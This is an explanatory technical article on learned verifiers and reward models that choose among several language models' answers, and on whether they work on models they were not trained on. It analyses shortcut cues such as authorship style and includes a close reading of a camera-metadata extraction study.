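# Learned verifiers that choose among answers from several language models, and whether they work on models they were not trained on

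## What a verifier does when several models answer the same question

A verifier is a program that takes a question and a proposed answer and scores how likely the answer is to be right. When several large language models answer the same question, a verifier can choose among their answers by scoring each one and returning the one with the highest score. The models that write the answers are called generators, and their answers to one question form the candidate pool. A learned verifier has been trained on answers labelled right or wrong. A language model that is prompted to judge answers without such training is called an LLM judge.

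Choosing among models' answers can help only because models fail on different questions. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, gave eight small open models from six model families 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. (A model family is one developer's line of models with a common architecture, data or training recipe, such as Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.) The best model got 60.7% right, and at least one of the eight was right on 91.3%. A perfect chooser would therefore have scored about 30 percentage points higher than the best model, but real choosers gain much less.

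### The pipeline

To build a learned verifier, researchers first have each generator answer a set of training questions, often many times, because a language model that samples its words at random can write a different solution on each attempt. They then label each answer as right or wrong. In mathematics a script can do this by comparing the final number with the known one, and in programming it can run tests. Where neither is possible, people have to read the answers. The script's labels are easy to produce but slightly inaccurate, because a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning counts as right.

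This produces a long list of triples: a question *x*, an answer *a* and a label *y*, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The developers train a classifier on the list, usually a language model with a small extra output that yields a number *r*(*x*, *a*) between 0 and 1. The standard training objective is binary cross-entropy, which for *N* labelled answers is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i \log r(x_i,a_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

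A right answer with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and the same answer with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the average, which moves the scores of right answers towards 1 and those of wrong answers towards 0. Because the formula has no term for the quality of the reasoning, the classifier can lower the loss by using any feature of the text that helps predict the label, including wording habits that only reveal which model wrote the answer.

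A verifier can also score an answer by the probability it assigns to an ordinary word. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In one variant, the verifier first writes out a check of the solution, and the score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 such checks.

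When a verifier is used, it has no labels showing which answers are correct. Suppose three models answer this question: "Pens come in packs of 12. Maria buys 4 packs and gives away 15 pens. How many does she have left?"

| Generator | Answer | Verifier's score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, the most accurate overall | 37 | 0.58 | no |
| Model B | 33 | 0.83 | yes |
| Model C | 48 | 0.12 | no |

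The verifier returns 33. Always using Model A would have given 37, and a vote would have ended in a three-way tie. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so 0.40 for Model B and 0.35 for Model A would have led to the same result. But if the verifier had missed Model A's subtraction error and scored that answer 0.90, the system would have returned 37 even though one of the other answers was correct. If all three answers had been wrong, it would still have returned one of them, unless its developers had set a minimum score.

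### Other ways to score and to choose

Some verifiers learn from pairs. The training data then consist of a better answer *a*⁺ and a worse answer *a*⁻ to the same question, and the usual objective is the Bradley–Terry loss, which Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write as

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,a^+) - r(x,a^-)\big)$$

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Such a model still gives each answer its own score, so picking the best of twenty is easy. The loss depends only on the difference, though. Adding 5 to every score for a question changes nothing, so nobody should read these scores as probabilities of being right.

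Other systems compare two answers and output the better one. *GenSelect* (2025) cites evidence that strong language models find errors more reliably by comparing answers, but notes that pairwise systems are awkward for picking one answer out of many. Twenty candidates make 190 pairs, and the verdicts can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

A verifier can also score each step of a solution separately. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict whether each step was correct, then multiplied the step probabilities to score the whole solution. Step scores locate the error, which a single right-or-wrong label cannot do. But when the solutions come from several models, multiplying puts a model that writes many small steps at a disadvantage. Five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90, while twenty give 0.67. Lightman and colleagues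 used one generator, which they had trained to put each step on its own line.

All of these methods choose after the models have answered. A router instead looks at the question, predicts which model will do best and sends the question only to that model. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) classifies routing as an ensemble "before inference" and choosing among finished answers as an ensemble "after inference". Routing takes less compute because only one model answers, but the router must choose without seeing the answers, which a verifier can read in full. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect choice. They attribute this gap to routers mostly learning which models are good on average, and suggest that progress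 may require looking at no less than part of a model's output.

The price is that every model in the pool has to run. Urso, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference*, make the trade explicit. Their system decides before any answer exists how many models to query, by maximising

$$\alpha\,\hat p + (1-\alpha)(1-\bar C)$$

where *p̂* is the estimated chance of success, *C̄* the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and α the weight on quality. With α at 0.3 it queried 1.3 models per question on average, for 0.13 US cents and a score of 70.75%. With α at 1 it queried 6.4 models, for 2.8 cents and 75.27%. They merged the answers by similarity, without a correctness verifier, but the bill for the extra models would be the same.

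### How to measure a choice

Two reference points frame most results. The best single model is the generator with the highest accuracy when used alone. Oracle accuracy is the accuracy of an imaginary selector that picks a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one. The share of the gap recovered places a real selector between them:

$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy after selection} - \text{best single model}}{\text{oracle accuracy} - \text{best single model}}$$

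In *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026), the best of seven models reached 95.3% on 555 multiple-choice questions, oracle accuracy was 99.8%, and a vote weighted by each model's past reliability reached 96.2%. The weighted vote therefore recovered 0.9 of the 4.5 points between the best model and the oracle, or 20%. Nee and colleagues report 67.7% because they measure from an unweighted vote, which reached only 88.6%. Both figures are correct, but someone who already has the best model gains only the 20%. That gap is about 25 questions, of which the weighted vote won five, so one more question answered correctly by chance would have raised the share by four points. Shihab and colleagues warn about this instability when the gap is small.

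Researchers usually pick the best single model by looking at the test results, which makes the ordinary margin of error too narrow. For the 30-point MMLU gap, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 25.5 to 36.2 points, while an interval that accounts for this selection runs from 18.1 to 42.6 points.

Oracle accuracy overstates a pool's ability on multiple-choice questions because it counts lucky guesses. Eight models guessing at random among four options would have an oracle accuracy of 90%. The eight models on MMLU did better than guessing, but some of their 91.3% must be luck, and a verifier can identify a luckily guessed answer as correct only by working out the answer itself. Luck in drawing a single sample from each model seems to matter little. When Lu and colleagues replaced single samples with the majority result of ten, oracle accuracy on their own benchmark fell only from 82.7% to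 81.7%.

Two further measures evaluate the verifier's scores. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores, read as probabilities, are from the actual rate of correct answers. Researchers sort answers into bins by score, find the gap between each bin's average score and its share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

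A verifier can do well on both measures and still be useless for choosing among answers. For example, a verifier might score 100 answers from a strong model that is right 90% of the time and 100 from a weak model that is right 30% of the time. It gives every answer from the strong model 0.9 and every answer from the weak model 0.3.

- Its AUROC pooled over both models is 0.81.
- Its within-model AUROC, computed on one model's answers at a time, is 0.5 for each.
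- Its calibration error is zero.
- It always picks the strong model, so it recovers none of the gap.

A third model might be right 60% of the time but write like the strong one. If the verifier also scores its answers at 0.9, the calibration error on them is 0.30. A pooled AUROC is therefore not very informative without the within-model figures. Even those mix easy and hard questions, whereas a selector only compares answers to the same question. Lu and colleagues therefore use a measure they call concordance, which counts only pairs of one correct and one incorrect model on the same question.

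### From one generator to many

Learned verifiers for language models took their present form in work on school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on grade-school problems and sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer and trained a verifier on the labelled solutions. At test time they sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

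Cobbe and colleagues started the verifier from the generator's parameters. This worked slightly better than starting from the original language model, and they suspected that a better model of the generator's language helped. A small verifier also did well with a large generator, which they took as a hint that the verifier might often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell apart a given generator's solutions. The 6-billion-parameter system's accuracy began to fall when it chose among more than 400 solutions, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly rated highly.

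In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared labels on final answers with labels on steps, again on grade-school problems, and found similar rates of wrong final answers. Lightman and colleagues used competition mathematics, a generator built on GPT-4, and far more labels, about 800,000 on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Their step-level verifier, which they call a reward model (a common name for a verifier, since its score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning), picked a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On fresh science and mathematics exams it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a verifier trained with labels on final answers only and 61.3% for a majority vote. These results are decent evidence that the verifier transfers to new questions, but they don't show whether it works on other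 models, because the solutions all came from the same generator.

These experiments needed only one generator, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues still described training verifiers on solutions from a fixed language model as the prevalent approach. A pool of several models is harder to keep fixed, because new models appear every few months and whoever runs the pool will want to add them.

The safe course is to collect and label fresh answers each time, and the cost depends heavily on who does the grading. To build the routing benchmark *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spent $2,771.84 on about 160,000 answers from 13 leading models, or under two cents an answer with grading included. Another 20 small models took about 1,000 hours of GPU time. A company could afford that, but Lightman and colleagues found human labels so expensive that they used a large verifier in place of human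 labelers for most of their comparisons.

If an existing verifier works on a new model's answers, it does not need to be retrained. Whether it works depends on whether it has learned what *PromptPort* (2026), a study of data extraction with six models, calls "transferable signals of correctness" or only "model-specific quirks". The direct way to find out is to leave one generator's answers out of the training data and then test the verifier on them.

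## Recognising a right answer versus recognising which model wrote it

A verifier can perform well without checking any answers. If it can tell which model wrote an answer, and its training data showed how often that model is right, it can rate the answer by the model's usual accuracy. This fails for a new model, because the verifier hasn't learned how accurate that model is.

A verifier can learn from two kinds of feature. A correctness cue, such as an incorrect subtraction, separates right from wrong answers whichever model wrote them. A model quirk, such as a habit of opening with "Certainly", reveals which model wrote the answer but does not itself make the answer right or wrong.

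### How easily a text reveals its author

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, sent the same chat prompts to five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 texts from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 texts per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They then altered the texts in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

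| Version of the text | Right author named |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

The classifier still identified the right model almost nine times in ten when the words were in random order, which makes an argument impossible to follow or check. The result for paraphrases is more of a problem, because it suggests that models also differ in what they write about, and rewording doesn't change that. Related models are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

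Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, ran a similar test on newer models, one from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4 31B. With a much simpler classifier and only 799 prompts, they identified the right model 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Accuracy was still 55.9% after they had a language model paraphrase every answer and removed the formatting, the punctuation and some words at the beginning and end.

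Accuracy depends heavily on the task, though. On prompts that Modarres and colleagues left out of training, the classifier identified the model that wrote 84.7% of the explanations, but only 35.9% of the rewrites of a given text and 39.4% of the texts combining given sources. Both teams used mostly open-ended prompts, while verifiers usually work on narrower tasks. A few extracted data fields probably reveal less about which model wrote them than a page of mathematical reasoning does, but neither team tested this. Newer models may also be harder to tell apart. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models from different laboratories share a dense style.

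### What a verifier gains by recognising the author

Suppose models A, B and C answer 90%, 60% and 30% of questions correctly, independently of one another, and a verifier can only identify which model wrote an answer, which it does perfectly. Cross-entropy is lowest when each score equals the share of right answers among those the verifier can't tell apart, so training leads it to score A's answers at 0.9, B's at 0.6 and C's at 0.3. Its average loss is then 0.54. A verifier with no information would score every answer at 0.6 and have a loss of 0.67, so recognising the author lowers the loss by a fifth.

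With 100 answers from each model there are 180 right answers and 120 wrong ones, which make 21,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 14,100 pairs, and 5,400 are ties that count half:

$$\text{pooled AUROC} = \frac{14{,}100 + 0.5 \times 5{,}400}{21{,}600} \approx 0.78$$

That looks respectable, but as in the earlier two-model example, the within-model AUROC is 0.5 and the verifier always picks the strongest model. Here that is A, which is right 90% of the time. All three models are wrong on 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 2.8% of questions, so oracle accuracy is 97.2%. The verifier recovers none of the gap between 90% and 97.2%.

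Training on pairs doesn't remove the incentive to recognise which model wrote an answer. When exactly one of A and C is right, it is A in 95% of cases, so a verifier trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can also do well by always preferring A's answer. The incentive disappears only if both answers in each pair come from the same model.

So a verifier that reliably beats the best single model must be using more than each model's average accuracy, but the extra information could still be quite shallow, such as the topic of the question. Suppose half of the questions are algebra and half are geometry. A is right on 98% of the algebra and 82% of the geometry, B on 30% and 90%, and C on 30% of both, so their overall accuracies are still 90%, 60% and 30%. A verifier that recognises the topic and which model wrote each answer will pick A for algebra and B for geometry, and get 94% right. If the errors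 are independent within each topic, oracle accuracy is 98.9%, so this verifier recovers 45% of the gap between A and the oracle without checking whether any answer is correct.

Even the within-model AUROC looks good now, at 0.72 for A and 0.81 for B, because it compares algebra answers with geometry answers. The shortcut helps unless both answers come from the same model and respond to the same question.

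Routers, which choose a model before any model has answered, use this kind of knowledge openly. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a common method that groups similar questions into clusters, ranks the models within each cluster, and sends a new question to the top model of the nearest cluster. In *Atlas* (2026), a system that directs questions to various models and tools, this method averaged 63.5% in familiar domains but 49.2% on unfamiliar tasks, where a router trained by reinforcement learning got 59.4%. Testing a verifier on new topics as well as new models should therefore expose some of its reliance on this shortcut.

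A verifier can also score well by recognising hard questions, without recognising which model wrote the answer. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared several ways to predict whether a program passes its tests from the output probabilities and internal activations of the model that wrote it. When they moved the predictors from one programming language to another, the pooled AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81, but among programs written for the same problem it was only 0.58 to 0.64. Each test used programs from one generator, so recognising the model that wrote a program can't explain the difference. The predictors had mostly learned which problems the generator tended to fail on, and Campos and colleagues conclude that the predictors are better at flagging problems for a proper check than at choosing among candidates.

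### Whether a verifier uses the shortcut

A verifier could therefore rely on which model wrote an answer. Some useful evidence on whether it does comes from experiments on other artefacts, meaning features that correlate with the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to quality.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, planted a cue in a reward model's training data. They took about 700,000 pairs of better and worse answers, put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the better ones, and trained the reward model on these pairs. To test it, they had a language model write 8 or 64 answers to each prompt and added the phrase to a random 5% to 50% of the answers, so that it had nothing to do with quality. The ordinary reward model picked answers that began with the phrase more often than a reward model trained with a remedy for such cues did.

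The remedy was to add training pairs that include answers to other questions. In these pairs, an answer to the actual question always beats an answer to a different one, even if the off-topic answer begins with the planted phrase, and two off-topic answers tie. When no phrase was planted, the same remedy raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%. But on the reasoning part, which is closest to what a correctness verifier does, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that artefacts matter less in mathematics and code.

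They also show that if an artefact and real quality are perfectly correlated in the training data, it is impossible to tell from the data which of the two determines the labels. With several generators, the correlation is rarely perfect. Every wrong answer from A and every right answer from C counts against the author shortcut, so training puts at least some pressure on the verifier to learn more than which model wrote the answer.

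The planted phrase was easy to learn, since Liu and colleagues added it only to better answers. Verifiers may also learn from weaker artefacts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied reward models whose training data slightly favoured jargon. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon, length or vagueness. On the jargon pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters more than half of the time. Across five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The slight preference for jargon in the training data plausibly led the reward models to favour it, but this is unproven because something else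 in the data could have had the same effect.

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, got the opposite result. Xin studied 700,000 multiple-choice questions in which the right option is always an excerpt from a real document and a language model wrote all the wrong ones. A model trained on them could learn to pick whatever looks like original text. This artefact was detectable but weak: a classifier that saw only five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, told the two kinds of option apart with an AUROC of 0.562. Xin then trained one small model on the original questions and another on a version in which every option was paraphrased, or only restyled if it was code. Restoring one wrong option to its original wording at test time lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for the model trained on the original data and by 2.7 points for the other. The original data had apparently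 not taught the model to use the artefact.

This is weak evidence that the models learned no shortcut. Both scored 28% to 30% on the unmodified test questions, where guessing gives 25%, so they had hardly learned anything after 60 training steps. The test is also a little odd, because the restored wrong option was machine-written and it is unclear why it should attract a model that prefers original text. But Xin's distinction between information being available and a model using it also applies to verifiers. If a classifier can identify which model wrote an answer, that shows only that the information is available. To find out whether a verifier uses it, researchers have to change which model wrote the answer, or the features that reveal it, and see how the scores change.

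### Test designs

The simplest change is to leave one model out of training and test on its answers. This detects the author shortcut only when the new model writes like one of the training models but differs in accuracy. Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers on five models and tested them on texts from a sixth. When Grok was left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its texts to ChatGPT. A verifier that relied on authorship would presumably score most of Grok's answers at ChatGPT's accuracy. If the two models were about equally accurate, those scores would be well calibrated and the verifier would seem to transfer. Leaving out each model in turn makes the result less likely to depend on such a coincidence, and the within-model AUROC of the left-out model helps to reveal it.

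Leaving one Qwen model out of the verifier's training data while keeping the others is a mild test, because Qwen models write so similarly. Leaving out the whole family is stricter, though researchers define families differently. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) treats base models and their post-trained versions as separate families, which seems sensible, since Sun and colleagues could tell the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B apart 96.8% of the time. Models can also pick up style from another family through training data. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the same Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier distinguished the two copies with 98.9% accuracy. A model from an unseen family may therefore have picked up its style from a seen one.

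The result also depends on which models' answers are in the test pool. If the pool mixes seen and unseen models, the seen ones dilute any loss. A fall of 0.10 in within-model AUROC on two of ten models lowers the average by only 0.02. For selection, the effect depends on which model is new. Suppose the verifier always ranks the new model's answers last. In the example with A, B and C, if C is the new model, this lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 points, because C alone is right on only 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.2% of questions. If A is the new model, accuracy can't exceed 72%. So a test that adds a weak model to a strong pool can't reveal much of this failure, although it would reveal a verifier that overrates the new model.

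A mixed pool shows what happens when somebody adds a model to a working system. Scoring only the unseen models' answers is a better way to measure transfer, because any loss then appears in full. The strictest version takes many answers to each question from a single unseen model. All the candidates then have the same author, topic and difficulty, so a verifier that relies only on these will choose at random. This version can't test whether the verifier scores different models on the same scale. A verifier might rank the new model's answers perfectly but score them all 0.2 too low, and a selector would then often choose worse answers from other models.

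### Controls

Several further comparisons help to separate the explanations:

- Run the same verifier on a pool of seen models only. If adding the unseen model doesn't raise accuracy above this level, the verifier is getting nothing from the new answers, even if the system as a whole beats the best single model.
- Keep the training size equal. Leaving a model out usually shrinks the training set, and a smaller training set can lower accuracy by itself. The fair comparison is between two verifiers trained on the same number of answers, one with the new model's answers among them and one without.
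- Remove the generator's name, if the verifier gets it. The correctness predictor of Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, has the name in its prompt and so doesn't need quirks to identify the author. Without the name, the text may still reveal it.
- Give the verifier only the question. Whatever accuracy remains comes from topic and difficulty.
- Give it only the answer. Whatever accuracy remains comes from the answer text.

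If a verifier picks good answers without seeing the question, that doesn't prove it is recognising which model wrote them. A worked solution often restates the problem and may contain errors that can be spotted without the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that truncating the question had little effect on how well mathematical reward models picked solutions. The reward models apparently relied mainly on the solution, although swapping in the wrong question did much more harm. In one set of tests, it lowered average accuracy to 24.0%, slightly below the baseline of 24.8%.

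Rewriting all the answers in one style doesn't necessarily hide which model wrote them, because the content can still point to the author. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested LLM judges, which tend to favour their own answers, by having them compare their answers to reading-comprehension questions with another model's. Replacing two words of a judge's answer with synonyms made the judge recognise it less often and choose its own wrong answers less often. But when the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both were in its own style, it recognised its own answer more often. Mahbub and Feng explain that, without a difference in style, the judge picked the answer it agreed with.

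Rewriting can also change whether an answer is right. In code, Xin changed only variable names, formatting and comments, because a paraphraser might fix the bug that made an answer wrong. Rewriting also leaves its own marks on the text, so Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each answer twice, once to add the feature under study and once to take it out again, and compared the two rewritten versions.

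A test can use pairs in which the right and wrong answers come from the same model, instead of rewriting the answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) does this, and as a result its right and wrong answers are almost equally long, averaging 562 and 561 tokens. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has separate tests for pairs from the same model and pairs from different models. A verifier that relies on authorship should do much better on pairs from different models, if those models differ in accuracy.

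If a test's right and wrong answers come from different sources, a verifier can score well by recognising the source. *AceMath* (2024) describes how the mathematics part of RewardBench pairs a right solution written by a person with a wrong one from GPT-4. The human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, so a reward model can tell them apart by style, and accuracy exceeds 95%. A later benchmark, RewardMATH, has GPT-4 rewrite the right solution and sets it against nine wrong ones from various models. Most reward models pick the right one about 30% of the time or less. The larger number of candidates explains part of this fall, but probably not all of it. A reward model that preferred the right solution to each wrong one 95% of the time, independently, would still pick it out of ten 63% of the time. The wrong solutions may also be harder to spot, so the comparison doesn't show how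 much of the fall is due to style.

RM-Bench tests whether reward models can pick the right answer even when the wrong one has a more elaborate style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, and the wrong answer has it in the hard pairs. A reward model that judges content should do well on both. A similar test could check whether a verifier relies on authorship, using questions that the strong model got wrong and the weak model got right.

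### What a small drop can mean

Suppose researchers train a verifier on answers from four models and find that its AUROC is only 0.02 lower on answers from a fifth. The verifier may have learned signs of correctness that hold for any model. It may instead have learned to recognise which model wrote an answer and how often that model is right, which would still work if the fifth model writes like one of the four and is about as accurate. Or it may be recognising hard questions. Models tend to fail on many of the same questions, so its scores would carry over even if it ignored the answers.

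The verifier may also transfer for a reason that has little to do with its training on correctness labels. Most verifiers start from a language model, which may be able to solve the question itself and compare its answer with the candidates. That is a good way to verify and would work on any generator's answers, but the verifier's generality would then not come from the labels. Running the same language model as a judge without the verifier training shows how much that training added.

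A small drop on unseen models can also have simpler explanations. A verifier that barely worked on the seen models has little room to get worse, because an AUROC of 0.55 is only 0.05 above chance. Many small differences are also noise. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so a measured drop of two points could easily reflect no real drop or a drop of five.

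A large drop is ambiguous too. Even a verifier that uses real cues to correctness will do worse if the new model makes subtler mistakes than the old models did, or uses a format that wasn't in the verifier's training data. A second verifier, trained on the same number of answers but including some from the new model, can partly distinguish these cases. If it does just as badly, the new model's answers are hard to judge. If it does much better, the new model's right and wrong answers differ in ways that the original verifier could have learned if it had been trained on them.

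## Camera data extraction: a small verifier tested on two left-out models

*PromptPort* turns short texts about photographs into database records. Its author, Varun Kotte of Adobe, had six open models extract the data and trained a small verifier to choose among their outputs. Kotte then trained the verifier twice more, each time leaving out two of the six models, and it did almost as well as before. Kotte concludes that the verifier had learned signs of correctness that carry over to new models. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit the narrower explanation that the verifier learned to extract camera data.

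### From a query to a record

Each input is a query such as "Shot with Canon EOS R5 at f/2.8, ISO 400". The output is a record in JSON, a text format for labelled data, with six fields: camera, lens, ISO (the sensor's light sensitivity), aperture, shutter speed and focal length. Any field the query doesn't mention should be null (empty). Kotte used 248,964 examples for training, 37,344 for tuning and 37,346 for testing. The models were Gemma-2B, Gemma-9B, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3 and StableLM. They belong to five families, not six as Kotte counts, because two are Gemmas.

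These models often find the right values but present them in a form that software can't read. Among the outputs that a strict parser rejected, 35% to 45% were valid JSON inside code fences, the marks that set off code in a document. Another 20% to 30% were JSON inside conversational prose. The rest had trailing comments, missing or extra fields, or broken syntax.

A fixed set of rules cleans each output before it goes to the verifier. The rules strip code fences, find the most plausible stretch of JSON by matching brackets, and repair small errors such as trailing commas. They also ignore capitalization in field names, write units in one notation (so "f2.8" and "f/2.8" match), and add any missing field as null.

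Kotte measures accuracy by F1, which penalises both wrong values and missed ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{right values}}{2 \times \text{right values} + \text{wrong values returned} + \text{true values missed}}$$

If the query gives an ISO of 400 and a model returns 800, that normally counts as one wrong value and one missed value. Cleaning raised every model's score:

| Model | F1, raw output | F1 after cleaning |
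|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 0.685 | 0.745 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.522 | 0.656 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.421 | 0.588 |
| Phi-3 | 0.284 | 0.398 |
| StableLM | 0.168 | 0.312 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.116 | 0.246 |

The verifier is DistilBERT, a compact version of the older language model BERT, with 66 million parameters. It takes the query and one model's cleaned record and returns the probability that the value in each of the six fields is correct. Kotte trained it with cross-entropy in about two hours on a single GPU.

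A policy with tuned thresholds then builds the final record field by field. It starts from the best single model, called the base, and has three options:

- Keep the base's value if its probability is above one threshold.
- Override it with another model's value if that value's probability is above a second threshold and substantially higher than the base's.
- Abstain, which means returning null, if no model's value reaches the threshold for keeping.

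Suppose Gemma-9B is the base and puts its record for the Canon query in code fences, while Mistral-7B adds a sentence of explanation after its record. A strict parser rejects both. The table shows what might happen after cleaning, with thresholds of 0.5 for keeping and 0.8 for overriding. The values and probabilities are invented, and the table omits the other four models.

| Field | Gemma-9B | Mistral-7B | Final record |
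|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Canon EOS R5 (0.97) | Canon EOS R5 (0.96) | Canon EOS R5 (keep) |
| Lens | Canon 50mm (0.08) | f/2.8 (0.05) | null (abstain) |
| ISO | null (0.06) | 400 (0.95) | 400 (override) |
| Aperture | f/2.8 (0.98) | f/2.8 (0.97) | f/2.8 (keep) |
| Shutter speed | null (0.99) | null (0.99) | null (keep) |
| Focal length | null (0.97) | null (0.96) | null (keep) |

Gemma-9B's raw output would score zero on this query because the parser gets no values from it. After cleaning, the output has two correct values and a made-up lens but lacks the ISO, so its F1 is 0.67. The final record has all three true values and nothing else, so its F1 is 1. Because the policy works on single fields, it can combine values from several models into a record that none of them produced.

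### Results with all six models

Kotte ran the test with two prompts, one without worked examples and one with three.

| | No examples in the prompt | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, raw | 0.685 | 0.599 |
| Best single model, cleaned | 0.745 | 0.678 |
| Verifier and policy | 0.890 | 0.842 |
| Oracle | 0.896 | 0.850 |

The fair starting point for the verifier is the cleaned baseline, since cleaning needs no verifier. From there, it recovered

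$$\frac{0.890 - 0.745}{0.896 - 0.745} = \frac{0.145}{0.151} \approx 96\%$$

of the gap, and 95% with the three-example prompt. Kotte reports that the system reaches 99.3% of the oracle's score. That is correct but not very informative, because the cleaned output of Gemma-9B already reaches 83% of it with no verifier at all.

The 96% may slightly overstate the verifier's performance, because the oracle picks one of the models' values for each field, while the policy can also return null. If the query gives a lens and all six models name the wrong one, the oracle presumably has to return a wrong lens, which counts as both a wrong value and a missed one. The policy can abstain, which counts only as a missed value. It abstained on 8.7% of fields, and 91.3% of those abstentions avoided an error. It overrode the base on 23.4% of fields and was right in 87.2% of those cases, so about 3% of all fields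 ended up with a wrong replacement.

Even with that allowance, the result is evidence against the verifier mainly recognising which model wrote a record. A verifier that used only each model's average accuracy would keep all of Gemma-9B's values and stay at 0.745. Adding information such as Mistral being better at lenses would hardly be enough to nearly close the gap, so the verifier must be using the content of the particular query.

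### The runs with two models left out

In both runs, Kotte trained the verifier on four models and tested it on the pool of all six, with the prompt without examples.

| Left out of training | F1 | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | 96% |
| Phi-3 and StableLM | 0.874 | 85% |
| Gemma-9B and Qwen-7B | 0.884 | 92% |

The shares are measured from the cleaned baseline of 0.745. Leaving out Gemma-9B and Qwen-7B roughly doubles the F1 gap to the oracle, from 0.006 to 0.012, and leaving out Phi-3 and StableLM nearly quadruples it, to 0.022, although both drops look small in absolute F1.

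The run that left Phi-3 and StableLM out of training is weak evidence that the verifier works on models it wasn't trained on. The verifier trained on the other four of the six models in the test pool, including the three most accurate. Phi-3 and StableLM are much less accurate, so they probably supply few correct values that the others miss, and a verifier that gave all their values a low score would have lost very little. Kotte doesn't report the score of the other four models alone, which would show whether these two contributed anything.

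Leaving out these weak models did more damage than leaving out the best one, which is a bit odd. The verifier may have overrated some of their mistakes because it had never seen mistakes of that kind, and the policy then put them into the final records. Or weak models may be valuable in training because they provide so many wrong values to learn from. The final F1 can't distinguish between these explanations, but the verifier's AUROC on each model's values would help.

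The run without Gemma-9B and Qwen-7B is a much better test. Kotte compares it with the same best single model as before, so Gemma-9B presumably remained the base. If so, the verifier had to decide, for every field of every query, whether to keep a value from a model it was not trained on. The most accurate model in its training data was Mistral-7B, at 0.656 after cleaning, and the other three were below 0.4. Those four alone probably could not reach 0.884, but this run also lacks the comparison needed to confirm that.

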